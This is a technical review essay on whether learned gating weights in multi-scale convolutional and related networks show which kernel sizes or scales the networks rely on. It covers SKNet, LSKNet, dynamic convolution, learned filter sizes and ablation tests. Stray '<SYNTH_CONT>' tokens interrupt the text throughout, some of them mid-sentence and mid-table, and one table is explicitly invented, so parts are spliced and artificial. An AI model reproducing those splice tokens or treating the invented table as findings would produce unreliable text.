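A crop that enlarges the object 1.5 times keeps only 44% of the image, and one that enlarges it 2 times keeps 25%. The crop removes most of the background and cuts off the edges of an object that filled the frame. It also increases the share of the image that a smaller object covers, from 20% to 45% for an enlargement of 1.5. SKNet's gate takes its input from each channel's average over the whole feature map, so the average of a channel that responds only to the object more than doubles, even if nothing in the network measures size.

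Gates that work from such averages can respond to simple properties of an image. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues, 2022) puts several copies of a block, called experts, side by side in an image classifier. The simpler version of its gate is much like SKNet's, with an average over the map followed by a fully connected layer, although it weights experts of the same design rather than different kernel sizes. In the earliest position, the gate sorted images by their dominant colours. One expert received its largest weights for oranges, roses, apples, sweet peppers and sunflowers, and another for dolphins, sharks, mountains, skyscrapers and the sea. If SKNet's early gates behave similarly, cropping away the sky or the grass could by itself shift the weights.

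Enlargement also makes texture coarser, since stripes 4 pixels apart are 8 pixels apart after doubling. The effect on the finest detail depends on when Li and colleagues cropped the images, and they specify only "a central cropping and subsequent resizing". If they cropped images already reduced to 224 pixels, the enlarged images lack the finest detail, because resizing can't create it. If they cropped the larger originals, the enlarged images may show detail on the object that wasn't visible before.

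The agreement between the 1,000 classes is therefore weaker evidence of semantic awareness than it seems. The same crop changes every image in similar low-level ways, whatever the image shows, so a gate that tracked only the coarseness of texture could shift in the same direction in every class. The effect appears in early blocks and vanishes in the last one, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits semantic awareness.

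The sizes involved also make it hard to see the gate as fitting a window to the object. Each position in the second-stage block is 8 pixels wide, so the 3×3 window covers 24 pixels and the nominal 5×5 window covers 40. An object enlarged from 100 to 150 pixels is much wider than either window both before and after the change. Earlier layers enlarge the receptive field, but they do so for both branches. Two further tests would help to separate the explanations. One would enlarge the object against an unchanged background, and the other would blur the image without enlarging anything.

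In the last block, the edges of the map may also affect the learned weights. The map is only 7×7 positions, so the dilated kernel often reaches past the border into the zero padding. All nine of the kernel's sampling points fall inside the map at just 9 of the 49 positions, compared with 25 for the ordinary 3×3 kernel. The two branches therefore differ in how much padding they sample as well as in scale.

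Even if a gate tracked object size perfectly, that wouldn't show that the network's answer depends on the branch the gate weights most heavily. Li and colleagues say that adaptive receptive fields "may underlie the model's superior performance", but they report no accuracy for the enlarged images and remove no branch from the trained network. They also retrained the network with an ordinary 3×3 kernel in both branches, so its gate could not choose between kernel sizes. This version's error on ImageNet is 20.91%, against 20.79% for the standard version. Summing a 3×3 and a 5×5 branch without a gate gives 21.76%, though with slightly fewer parameters. Much of the gate's benefit may therefore have nothing to do with choosing a scale.

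That network would be a good control for the enlargement experiment. If one of its two 3×3 branches also gained weight as objects grew, the shift in the standard SKNet would no longer be evidence that it selects larger windows for larger objects. Pavlitska and colleagues' work suggests that this could happen. They also put identical experts into RetinaNet, which detects objects on five feature maps, from small objects on the finest to large ones on the coarsest. In one version, an expert received 90% of the weight on the coarsest map and none on the finest. They conclude from such differences that the experts specialise in objects of distinct sizes, although every expert uses the same kernel sizes.

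### Context in aerial photographs

*Large Selective Kernel Network for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2023) applies kernel selection to aerial photographs, on the premise that different objects need different amounts of context to be recognised. A soccer field is recognisable by its own lines, but a bridge looks like a road unless the water around it is visible.

LSKNet differs from SKNet in ways that affect what its weights mean. It applies a 5×5 kernel, then applies a 7×7 kernel with dilation 3 to the result, so the first output covers 5×5 positions and the second covers 23×23. A sigmoid function gives each output a separate weight between 0 and 1 at every position in the map. The weights can therefore vary across the image, which SKNet does not allow, but they are not shares of a total, so both weights at a position can be 0.9.

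To compare object categories, Li, Hou and colleagues multiply each weight by the receptive field of its kernel, add up the results over the whole network and divide by the area of the boxes drawn around the labelled objects. Bridges have the highest ratio, and soccer fields have a very low one. Dividing by area is a problem because it raises the ratio for small objects whatever the weights are. Suppose the weighted receptive fields add up to 1,000 in each of two photographs, one with bridges covering 2,000 pixels and one with soccer fields covering 10,000. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, and this fivefold difference comes entirely from the areas of the boxes.

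Their other measure avoids this by taking the difference between the two weights in each block. Bridges again score highest, then roundabouts, then soccer fields. Li, Hou and colleagues describe the measure as the larger kernel's weight minus the smaller one's, but their formula takes the absolute value, so weights of 0.7 and 0.4 score the same as 0.4 and 0.7. If the plotted values follow the formula, they show how unequal the weights are but not which kernel has the larger weight. The scenery could also explain some of the ranking, because photographs of bridges contain more water than those of soccer fields. Li, Hou and colleagues cite the ranking's agreement with common sense as support for their reading. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this agreement makes the reading plausible but has no bearing on whether the reading is faithful.

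They trained variants of the network on DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs with 15 categories of object, but did not remove any kernel from the trained network. The network scored 81.31 in mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100, with the position-by-position gate and 80.94 without any gate. The ungated variants with receptive fields of 11, 23, 29 and 39 positions all scored between 80.80 and 80.94. Overall accuracy thus hardly depended on receptive field size, though an average over 15 categories could hide a large effect on bridges.

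Per-category scores give mixed support. Li, Hou and colleagues compare a larger LSKNet with Oriented R-CNN, the detector they built it into. If bridges and roundabouts depend on the wide context that LSKNet provides, their scores should improve more than those for soccer fields.

| Category | Oriented R-CNN | With LSKNet-S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 61.09 | 63.13 | +2.04 |
| Roundabout | 70.80 | 69.58 | −1.22 |
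| Soccer field | 72.21 | 71.72 | −0.49 |

Bridges gained, but roundabouts lost more than soccer fields did. The two detectors differ in much more than kernel size, so this comparison is a weak test.

LSKNet's successors include an extended journal version accepted in 2024 and Strip R-CNN, a 2025 detector with long, thin kernels that scored 82.75 on DOTA, according to the project's notes as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Others have adopted the network along with this interpretation of its weights, which has become part of the network's standard description. For example, *UFO-DETR* (2026), a detector for tiny objects in drone photographs, uses LSKNet partly because it "can adaptively adjust its spatial receptive field".

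### Patterns across depth

Li, Hou and colleagues also report, with some surprise, that LSKNet usually favours its larger kernel in shallow layers and its smaller one in deep layers. They suggest that the network gathers wide context early so that later layers can build on it. This pattern is the reverse of what Szegedy and colleagues expected of Inception, and of the claim that the microscope-fusion network handles detail first and structure later. Because both orders can be explained plausibly, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the weights show which scales the network relies on.

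The claim about the microscope network also conflicts with its reported weights. Gong and Wang (2026) examined the softmax weights in four of its layers. In three of them, including the earliest, the medium kernel has about 58% of the weight and the small and large kernels have about 17% each. These figures add up to only 92%, although softmax weights must sum to 100%. Even with this discrepancy, the earliest layer does not favour the small kernel. Only the bottleneck, the layer with the coarsest map, fits the claimed pattern, with about 45% of the weight on the large kernel.

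The 58% itself has little meaning. The three convolutions are linear and feed directly into their weighted sum. The gate's only input is the microscope's slit width, and Gong and Wang found that the weights barely change across the whole range of widths. They take this to mean that the network uses the convolutions for a fixed kind of local processing and adapts to the slit in other ways. Because the branches are linear and the weights are nearly constant, the rescaling in the previous section works almost perfectly, so virtually the same network could have 58% of the weight on its small kernel.

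The compact image classifier with attention branches at three depths provides better evidence, because *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones* also measures the size of each branch's contribution. The classifier's branches use self-attention, so they are only an analogue of kernel-size branches. On 2,000 validation images, the branch's gated output was 27.2% as large as the trunk's signal in the earliest stage, 45.4% in the next and 66.3% in the last. The gates were 0.258, 0.451 and 0.720, so the branch's output before gating was about 105%, 101% and 92% as large as the trunk's signal. The scaling problem is therefore minor here, and the gates give a fair picture of how much each branch adds.

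The gate weights do not show that the network relies more on global context in its later layers. To save computation, the design restricts attention in the first of the three stages to windows of 7×7 positions, which are 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Attention in the other two stages covers the whole map. The smallest gate therefore belongs to the only branch without global attention, so the weights can't show how the network would have weighted global attention at that depth.

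### Whether anyone removed a branch

None of these kernel-size studies removed a branch from the trained network whose weights it reported, and neither did the compact classifier's test. That test compared a network trained with all three attention branches to one trained without any, using the same starting point and image order. Accuracy was 73.88% with the branches and 72.92% without. This is good evidence that the branches help as a group, though each network was trained only once. It doesn't show whether the last branch, which had the largest gate, contributed more to the gain than the first.

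Pavlitska and colleagues altered a trained gate by giving all the weight to one expert at a time. In their classifiers, an expert's average weight for a class correlated with its accuracy on that class when it worked alone, at 0.87 under one training penalty and 0.58 under another. The weights were therefore informative about which classes each expert classified well, but this doesn't establish that the network relied on the experts with the most weight. In the detector, each expert working alone still found the relevant objects in an example photograph, although their confidence varied and two also reported objects that weren't there.

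A model of molecules offers the most direct comparison between the weight on a scale and the effect of leaving that scale out. *Machine Learning Multiscale Interactions* (Solé, Suárez-Dou and colleagues, 2026) presents MuSE, which predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. MuSE describes the molecule atom by atom, and again with neighbouring atoms merged into fewer, coarser units. For each atom, a softmax gate weights the descriptions at the different scales and adds them. The gate weights scales of a molecule, not kernel sizes or image scales.

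The paper's main text describes these weights as "an interpretable routing of information across the hierarchy". But according to its supplement, they should not be read as each scale's contribution to the energy, because the model computes the energy only after mixing the scales.

| Study | Pattern in the weights | What the study left out or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SKNet | 5×5 weight rises with object size, except in the last block | Other sets of kernels, each in a newly trained network |
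| Li, Hou and colleagues, LSKNet | Weights differ most for bridges | The gate, in a newly trained network |
| Gong and Wang | Medium kernel dominates in three of four layers | The three kernels and an attention setting together, in a newly trained network |
| *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones* | Attention branch grows with depth | All three attention branches, in a newly trained network |
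| Pavlitska and colleagues | Experts' weights differ by colour, class or map level | All experts but one, in the trained network |
| Solé and colleagues, MuSE | Finest scale has the largest weights | One or more coarse scales, in newly trained models |

Solé and colleagues trained separate models with one, two, three and four scales. They tested the models on a stretched-out chain of 15 alanine amino acids, comparing the predictions with a quantum-mechanical calculation of how moving one atom changes the force on another. With one scale, the predicted effect faded far too quickly with distance, and with two it still collapsed between distant atoms. The third scale brought the main improvement. The predictions then followed the reference over most of the range, with an R² of 0.917 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect match. A fourth scale raised R² only to 0.954.

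Yet in the three-scale model, the third scale's weights are mostly below about 25%, while the finest scale's are between 55% and more than 90% for many atoms. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement, because a nine-layer single-scale network with the same number of parameters did not recover the long-range effects. A more likely explanation is that forces between distant atoms are tiny compared with those between neighbours, so the model needs only a small share of coarse information to represent them. This is a clear case of a model needing a scale that has a small weight, but because the comparison is between separately trained models, it doesn't show how the trained three-scale model would perform if its third scale were removed.

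## How the weights differ between datasets, and what else changes them

Suppose a network trained on photographs of fabric puts most of its weight on small kernels, and another of the same design trained on photographs of bark puts most of its weight on large ones. The difference may arise because fine detail identifies fabrics and coarse structure identifies bark, but it could also come from differences in image resolution, number of training steps or random initialization. Even if it does come from the data, it doesn't show whether either trained network relies on the kernels it weights most heavily.

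The weights in the previous section don't allow a comparison between datasets, because SKNet and LSKNet also differ in their kernels, gates and tasks. Li and colleagues trained SKNet on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, as well as on ImageNet, but they changed the network for the CIFAR sets. They replaced the 5×5 kernel in the second branch with a 1×1 kernel to prevent overfitting, according to the *Supplementary Material for "Selective Kernel Networks"*. A weight of 0.6 on the second branch would therefore favour the larger kernel on ImageNet and the smaller one on CIFAR. The CIFAR network also has 29 layers instead of 50.

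### Networks that learn the size itself

Some networks learn a filter's size as a continuous number instead of weighting a few fixed sizes. These networks allow the clearest comparisons between datasets, because the learned number directly sets the filter's width, and scaling a branch's output can't have the same effect as changing that width.

*Resolution learning in deep convolutional networks using scale-space theory* (Pintea, Tomen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example called N-JetNet. Each of its filters is a weighted sum of derivatives of a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve used to blur images. The network learns the weights and σ, the Gaussian's standard deviation measured in feature-map positions. A larger σ blurs away more fine detail. The layer cuts the filter off at a width of 2⌈kσ⌉ + 1 positions, where k is a constant and the brackets mean rounding up. With k = 2, a σ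 of 1 gives a 5×5 filter and a σ of 2.82 gives a 13×13 filter.

To check that σ follows the data, Pintea and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, and on copies enlarged 1.5 and 2 times. The learned σ was about 2.11 for the 1.5-times copies and 2.82 for the 2-times copies, a ratio of 1.34, compared with 1.33 for the image sizes. The match with the original size is less exact, which they attribute to enlarging images that were already made of pixels. This is strong evidence that a learned size can track image scale, because the digits were the same and the experimenters knew the right ratio in advance.

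They also trained networks to label the pixels of scenes made from four pictures of clothing. In some training sets every item had the same size, and in another the sizes varied by up to a factor of four. They report that σ adapted to both the average size of the items and the variation in size. If σ differs between two real datasets, their objects could therefore differ in average size or in how much their sizes vary.

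Comparing later layers between datasets is harder, because many versions of N-JetNet also use σ to set how much the feature map shrinks. In most of the N-JetNet experiments, the width shrinks by a factor of (1/2)^(σ/4), so a σ of 2 leaves 71% of the width. A σ of 2 in the next layer then covers 2.8 positions of the earlier map. If two datasets lead to different values of σ in the first layer, equal values in the second correspond to different sizes in pixels.

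In *Scale Learning in Scale-Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Basting, Bruintjes and colleagues use a network that applies each filter at three sizes and learns both the smallest size and the ratio of the largest to the smallest. They trained it on three datasets of MNIST digits, enlarged by random factors from 1 up to 2.83, 4.76 and 8. When they fixed the ratio by hand and tried several values, the best were 2.34, 4.76 and 5.35 respectively. The sizes of the digits therefore affect which filter sizes work best.

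When the network learned the range from a starting value of 3, it ended at 3.39, 3.32 and 4.20. The dataset with the widest variation has a clearly larger range, but the other two are in the wrong order. The learned ranges still reduced accuracy very little. On the middle dataset, a learned range of 3.32 gave an error of 2.51%, and the best fixed range of 4.76 gave 2.50%. If such different ranges perform equally well, training is unlikely to move the range from one to the other, and the learned value shows little about the data.

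Perzanowski and Lindeberg found something similar with more varied images in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024). They built networks from Gaussian derivatives and trained them on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Learning the filter sizes usually improved results only slightly over fixed sizes that increase by a constant ratio. In some cases, the learned sizes also increased by close to that ratio.

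The amount of blur a small σ produces also depends on how the software turns a continuous Gaussian into a grid of numbers. Perzanowski and Lindeberg compare several methods, and their finest filters start from a σ of about 0.35 pixels. At that size, in one dimension, taking the height of the curve at each pixel's centre and normalising gives filter values of about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so the filter's actual standard deviation is 0.19. Averaging the curve over each pixel gives 0.08, 0.84 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A third method uses a version of the Gaussian defined on the grid itself, and its standard deviation matches σ exactly. To produce the same blur, a network would have to learn a different σ under each method. The discrepancy almost disappears by σ = 2, so it matters most when the weights learned on one of the datasets favour very fine filters.

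### Where training starts

Basting and colleagues repeated training from several starting values. The table gives the learned range and its standard deviation for runs in which the smallest filter size started at 2.

| Starting range | Learned range, digits enlarged up to 2.83 times | Learned range, digits enlarged up to 4.76 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.41 ± 0.17 | 2.93 ± 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 3.64 ± 0.65 | 3.31 ± 0.09 |
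| 6.0 | 5.34 ± 0.28 | 4.88 ± 0.01 |

Changing the starting value moved the learned range by 2.9 on the first dataset and 1.9 on the second, while changing the dataset moved it by about 0.5 at most. When the smallest filter size started at 2, the dataset with more variation in size ended up with the narrower range from two of the three starting values. When the smallest filter size started at 1, that dataset had the wider range from all three, as expected. Which of these datasets gets the wider range therefore depends on a setting unrelated to the images.

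The error rates again differ too little to guide training much. On the first dataset, they were 2.26%, 2.37% and 2.36% for the three rows of the table. Chance also affects the average range, which was 3.64 here and 3.39 in the earlier runs with the same settings.

The starting value doesn't always determine the learned one. Pintea and colleagues started σ at 1.0, which had given the best accuracy of three fixed values on CIFAR-10, and training on the enlarged digits raised it to 2.82. All the digits were enlarged by the same factor, so a single σ could suit them all. Real datasets contain objects of many sizes and are probably closer to the case that Basting and colleagues studied.

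Gates show the same dependence on their starting point even when the dataset stays the same. *KernelWarehouse* (Li and Yao, 2024) builds convolution kernels from a shared set of small pieces, mixed using weights computed from each image. The pieces all have the same dimensions, so these weights are evidence about gates in general and not about image scale. Early in training, a schedule ties each mixture to an assigned piece, then gradually lets the gate set the weights. Li and Yao averaged the final weights over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that, in most mixtures, the largest weight was still on the piece assigned at the start.

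In the largest version, one network started with one piece per mixture and another started with four. They classified 76.05% and 76.03% of the images correctly, but their learned weights still depended strongly on the initial assignment. Someone who saw only the weights might have thought the networks were trained on different datasets.

The gate function also affects the weights. Li and Yao's own function allows negative weights, unlike a softmax or a sigmoid. With the same design and data, the functions produced clearly different weights. Accuracy was 74.77% with their function, 72.67% with a softmax and 72.09% with a sigmoid. Comparing a softmax gate on one dataset with a sigmoid gate on another would therefore mix the effect of the function with the effect of the data.

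Other parts of the training objective can increase or decrease the learned sizes. *FlexConv* (Romero, Bruintjes and colleagues, 2021) starts with a kernel as large as the image and multiplies it by a Gaussian mask whose width the network learns. Its network has no internal pooling, so a kernel of a given size covers the same number of pixels at every depth. On CIFAR-10, all the masks started at the same small width, and after training they were larger in deeper layers. The starting width can't explain this pattern, but masks in different layers may also have received gradients of different strength.

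Romero and colleagues also added a penalty on very fine patterns in the kernels, so that the network would still work on larger images. The penalty applies when a kernel's highest frequency exceeds a limit, and a mask of width w adds 1/(πw) to that frequency. In their units, where the kernel extends from −1 to 1, a width of 0.25 adds 1.27 and a width of 0.5 adds 0.64. Widening the mask therefore reduces the penalty regardless of what is in the images. They noticed that this steers the network towards large kernels, and by default they leave the mask out of the calculation.

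The limit depends on image resolution. It is about 4 for images 16 pixels wide and 8 for images 32 pixels wide. If the penalty included the mask, it would affect the learned sizes more strongly at one resolution than at another, even for the same photographs.

### When little gradient reaches the size

*FLEX-LBP* (Alimoussa and El Kaid, 2026) compared learned sizes across several texture datasets, with five random seeds for each. Its model compares each pixel with eight neighbours on a circle, turns the comparisons into a code and counts how often each code occurs in the image. Three branches use small, medium and large circles, and training adjusts their radii. The model is not a convolutional network, but each radius corresponds to a kernel size.

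On a set of 1,360 training images from Outex, a collection of textures, the largest circle grew in all five runs, from 10.00 pixels to an average of 10.21 with a standard deviation of 0.16. On images of colorectal tissue it shrank in all five runs, from 10.00 to an average of 9.39 with a standard deviation of 0.08. It also shrank in every run on datasets of bark, wood flooring and assorted materials. The gap of 0.82 pixels between the Outex and tissue averages is about five times the larger standard deviation, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The direction of change probably depends on the data.

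The size of the change is much harder to interpret. The training objective pulls every radius back towards its starting value, and fixed bounds limit how far it can move. The radii also receive a weak gradient. In one run on the bark images, the gradients for the colour settings and the comparison thresholds were about 290 and 275 times as large as those for the radii. The optimiser rescales each parameter's steps, so these ratios measure sensitivity, not how far the parameters moved. Alimoussa and El Kaid say the gradient is weak because shifting a sampling point by a fraction of a pixel barely changes the brightness it picks up. They conclude that the learning of radii is limited more by this weak signal than by scale being unimportant.

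Their other results support this conclusion. They used two sets of starting radii and bounds, one starting at 2, 5 and 8 pixels and the other at 2, 6 and 10. Swapping the sets and training again changed accuracy by between −3.16 and +4.39 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Scale evidently affects this model's accuracy, yet training moved the largest circle by less than a pixel in both examples above. A learned size that stays near its starting value is therefore poor evidence that scale doesn't affect the network.

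A change in size can recur every time a network is trained without improving accuracy much, so accuracy has to be measured separately. On the bark images, the largest circle shrank in all five seeds, but learning the radii, angles and thresholds together raised accuracy by only 0.12 points over the fixed version. The improvement was not statistically significant in any seed.

Each new seed changed the order of the training images, which images were held out for validation and a small random part of the colour settings, but the radii always started from the same values. The standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.08 therefore don't include the effect of the starting size, which was the largest effect in Basting and colleagues' experiments.

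### Resolution and the amount of training

Alimoussa and El Kaid resized all images to 128 pixels across. The tissue images were originally 150 pixels across, so their learned radius of 9.39 corresponds to 11.0 original pixels. An Outex image that needed no resizing would keep its radius of 10.21. Tissue would then have a smaller radius than Outex in resized pixels but a larger one in original pixels. A claim that one dataset favours finer structure than another therefore needs to specify whether the radii are in resized or original pixels.

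The number of training images may matter too. Alimoussa and El Kaid trained on a smaller Outex set of 680 images, with the same 68 classes, lighting and camera resolution. The largest circle grew in only three of five seeds on that set, compared with all five on the 1,360-image set. Both sets had the same kinds of textures, so less data or less training could plausibly explain the less consistent result, but the experiment was not designed to separate these two explanations.

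A model usually gets fewer updates when it trains on a small dataset. Given the batch sizes and the images held out for validation, the model made about 1,700 updates on the larger Outex set and at most about 500 on the 114 images of wood flooring. A parameter with a weak gradient may barely change in so few updates. If a gate starts with equal weights, a short training run can leave them nearly equal, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that all scales matter equally for the dataset.

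### A comparison that could isolate the data

A fair comparison would use the same network, gate function, starting values, image size, number of training images and number of updates for every dataset. It would also need several runs per dataset with different seeds, to check whether the weights differ more between datasets than between runs on the same dataset.

One dataset should also appear a second time with every image enlarged by a known factor, as in the MNIST test of Pintea and colleagues. Textures are convenient for this because they fill the frame. An experimenter can enlarge a large photograph of fabric by a factor of 1.5, which makes every thread 1.5 times as thick, and then cut a window 224 pixels wide from both the original and the enlarged version. The two windows have the same dimensions and no empty border.

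In this invented example, an experimenter trains a network five times on each of three datasets. The network's first layer has a fixed gate over a 3×3 and a 5×5 branch.

| Training images (invented results) | Weight on the 5×5 branch in five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 0.41, 0.50, 0.38, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Bark | 0.52, 0.61, 0.47, 0.58, 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
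| Fabric, enlarged 1.5 times | 0.46, 0.40, 0.49, 0.42, 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The means for fabric and bark differ by 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.03 calculated from the variation between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A single run per dataset could have given 0.50 for fabric and 0.47 for bark, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Enlarging the fabric so that every thread was 1.5 times as thick raised the mean weight by only 0.01, well within the standard error. Since this large, known change in scale had no measurable effect on the gate, the difference between fabric and bark probably comes from something else, such as colour or contrast. If the enlarged fabric had averaged 0.53, scale would have been a reasonable explanation. A network that learns σ allows a stricter check, because the expected value is known. If σ is 1.4 on the original fabric,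 it should be close to 2.1 on the enlarged version.

The experimenter should also record the contribution ratios. If the 5×5 branch supplied 48% of the gated output for fabric and 47% for bark, the 0.11 gap in the weights would not mean that the network relies more on the larger kernel for bark.

The runs should also include more than one starting weight. Suppose the 5×5 weight for fabric ends at 0.36 when it starts at 0.3, and at 0.53 when it starts at 0.7. The starting weight then accounts for a difference of 0.17, more than the 0.11 between fabric and bark, so the experimenter would need to show that the weight for bark ends higher than the weight for fabric from both starting points.

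## Experiments that change the gates of a trained network

An experimenter can test whether a trained network depends on its gating weights by replacing them and leaving everything else unchanged. If accuracy falls, the network depends on those weights, but they may not show which branch it relies on.

The layer described earlier computes 0.8·U₃ + 0.2·U₅. Its twin computes the same result with a 3×3 branch output four times as large, a 5×5 branch output a quarter as large and the two weights swapped. Setting both weights to 0.5 changes the original layer's result to 0.5·U₃ + 0.5·U₅ and the twin's to 2·U₃ + 0.125·U₅. The twin's result is now much further from what it was, so this test would probably do more damage to its network, although the two networks behaved identically before.

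The experimenter can avoid this problem by instead giving each branch its average weight over many images, or the weight that the gate computed for a different image. Multiplying a branch's output by a number and dividing its weight by the same number then still cancel out. Both replacements test whether the weights need to fit the image, not whether a larger weight marks a more important branch.

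### Four kernels of the same size

*Dynamic Convolution* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reports an early set of tests that change the gates of a trained network. Each layer has four kernels of the same size, and a gate much like SKNet's computes four softmax weights from the layer's input. The layer adds the weighted kernels into a single kernel and applies it to that input. Because the kernels don't differ in size, the gate is only an analogue of a kernel-size gate.

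Chen and colleagues trained a compact network of this kind on ImageNet, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. They then changed the weights in every gated layer at once.

| Weights in the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned weights | 69.4% |
| Equal weights | 36.0% |
| Another image's weights | 27.3% |
| The image's own weights, shuffled among the kernels | 14.8% |
| Only the kernel with the largest weight | 0.1% |

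Using another image's weights does more damage than using equal weights, even though the other image's weights are ones the gate actually produces. This is good evidence that the network needs weights that fit the image. The shuffled-weight result shows that the kernels are not interchangeable.

The last row shows the risk of treating the kernel with the largest weight as "the kernel used". Chen and colleagues found that the weights are nearly equal in early layers and concentrated on a few kernels in late ones. When all four weights are close to 0.25, keeping only the top kernel discards about three quarters of the mixture. For example, if one entry has the values 2.0, −1.0, 0.5 and −0.3 in the four kernels, and the weights are 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, the mixed kernel's entry is about 0.37. The top kernel's entry is more than five times as large.

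The outputs also have the wrong magnitude. If the four kernels have equal norms and are uncorrelated, their average has half the norm of any one of them. A single kernel then gives outputs about twice as large as those used to compute batch normalisation's stored statistics, and the error carries over into the next layer.

The 0.1% result doesn't show that the top kernel is unimportant or that it would fail in every layer. It might account for most of the output in late layers, where the weights are concentrated, but Chen and colleagues didn't test those layers separately. In the SKNet blocks that Li and colleagues plotted, the average weights split at most about 0.6 to 0.4, so calling the 5×5 kernel "the kernel used" would ignore at least about 40% of the weight.

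### Early and late layers

Chen and colleagues also equalised the weights in some layers and kept the learned ones in others. They grouped the layers by the width of their input maps, from 112 positions in the earliest gated layers to 7 in the last.

| Map width | Accuracy with learned weights at this width and all smaller ones | Accuracy with learned weights at this width and all larger ones |
|---|---|---|
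| 112 | 69.4% | 37.9% |
| 56 | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| 28 | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| 14 | 67.0% | 50.9% |
| 7 | 57.3% | 69.4% |

Learned weights in only the last two groups give 67.0%, close to the 69.4% from learned weights in all groups, while learned weights in only the first three give 42.5%. This network therefore relies more on the gates in its late layers.

Equalising the early weights changes little because they were nearly equal to begin with, so this result doesn't show that the early kernels matter less. A layer with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 could depend heavily on all four kernels and still be unharmed by this test. The same would apply to a kernel-size gate that splits its weight almost evenly between 3×3 and 5×5 kernels.

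The drop in performance from equalising a gate also depends on whether the other gates have been equalised. For the earliest group, the drop is 0.3 points when all the other gates keep their learned weights and 1.9 points when all the others are already equal, so no single figure measures how much that group's gates matter.

### Temperature and concentrated weights

How concentrated the weights are depends partly on a setting that the designer chooses. The softmax temperature τ divides the gate's scores z before the exponentials:

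weight of kernel k = e^(z_k/τ) / (sum of e^(z_j/τ) over all kernels j)

With scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the first kernel's weight is 0.87 at τ = 1 and 0.27 at τ = 30. The first weight would suggest to a reader that the gate had selected one kernel, and the second that it had weighted all four almost equally.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate network at each of several temperatures. For comparison, an ordinary network with one kernel per layer reached 65.4%.

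| Temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 65.7% |
| 10 | 67.5% |
| 20 | 69.4% |
| 30 | 69.4% |
| 40 | 69.2% |
| 30, falling to 1 over the first 10 epochs | 69.9% |

They attribute the poor result at τ = 1 to the weights being concentrated almost entirely on one kernel early in training, which lets only a few kernels learn at a time. The last row supports this explanation, since a low temperature does no harm once the kernels have had time to learn.

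Temperature doesn't fully determine the weights, because a gate can compensate with larger scores. At τ = 30, raising a score from 3 to 90 brings its weight back to 0.87. The late layers of the network in the gate tests learned concentrated weights even at a temperature of 30. But calling one network more "selective" than another means little unless both have the same temperature.

### Gates in networks that solve equations

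Niu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture—Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, changed the trained gates of networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. Each network takes a point in space, or in space and time, and outputs the solution's value there. In each of four hidden layers, two small encoders transform the coordinates, and a softmax gate weights the two results separately for every channel. The encoders have the same form, so this gate is another analogue of a kernel-size gate.

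All the gates started with a weight of 0.5 on each of the two encoders, and training made the weights very uneven. Niu and colleagues measured this with an entropy that is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when one encoder has all the weight. It fell to about 0.45 for the Burgers equation, 0.34 for the Helmholtz and 0.42 for the Klein–Gordon. A single gate with an entropy of 0.45 would split its weight about 0.91 to 0.09.

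They then tried four replacements in the trained networks:

- equal weights
- each channel's average weight over all inputs
- the learned weights permuted across inputs
- the two encoders' weights swapped

Every replacement increased the error in all five runs on all three equations. The increase reached roughly 100 to 1,000 times on the Burgers equation and 10 to 100 times on the other two. Permuting the weights is the most informative test because it keeps every learned value and breaks only the link between those values and the input.

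These increases are too large to measure how much useful information the gates supply. On Helmholtz, the average error with the learned gates was 6% of the size of the true solution. Outputting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%, which is about 17 times as large, so any greater increase means the network did worse than outputting zero.

Niu and colleagues also trained simpler networks from scratch and got very different results. The table shows errors as multiples of the error with the learned gate.

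| Change | Burgers | Helmholtz | Klein–Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights after training | about 100–1,000 | about 10–100 | about 10–100 |
| Train with equal weights | 3.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Train with a fixed gate | 2.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Train a plain network of the same size | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The versions with equal weights and fixed gates have only about 9,000 parameters, while the full network has nearly 60,000, so their smaller size may explain part of their disadvantage. The trained networks depend heavily on their gates, but the plain network, which has neither encoders nor gates, does nearly as well on two of the three equations, with an error only about 20% higher.

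Dynamic convolution shows the same contrast. Equalising the weights over kernels after training lowers accuracy by 33.4 points, while an ordinary network trained with one kernel per layer is only 4.0 points less accurate than the unaltered dynamic network and has half as many parameters.

### Unfamiliar internal states

The gap arises because the later layers learned to process the sums that the learned weights produce. Changing the weights gives those layers sums they never received in training, and the resulting errors add to the effect of whatever the change removed.

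Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Every constant removes all the information that the output carried about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

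They tested this on GPT-2, a language model, using sentences it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a value taken from another input, and 33.0% as much as the component's average value. Most of the damage in ordinary tests therefore came from spoofing.

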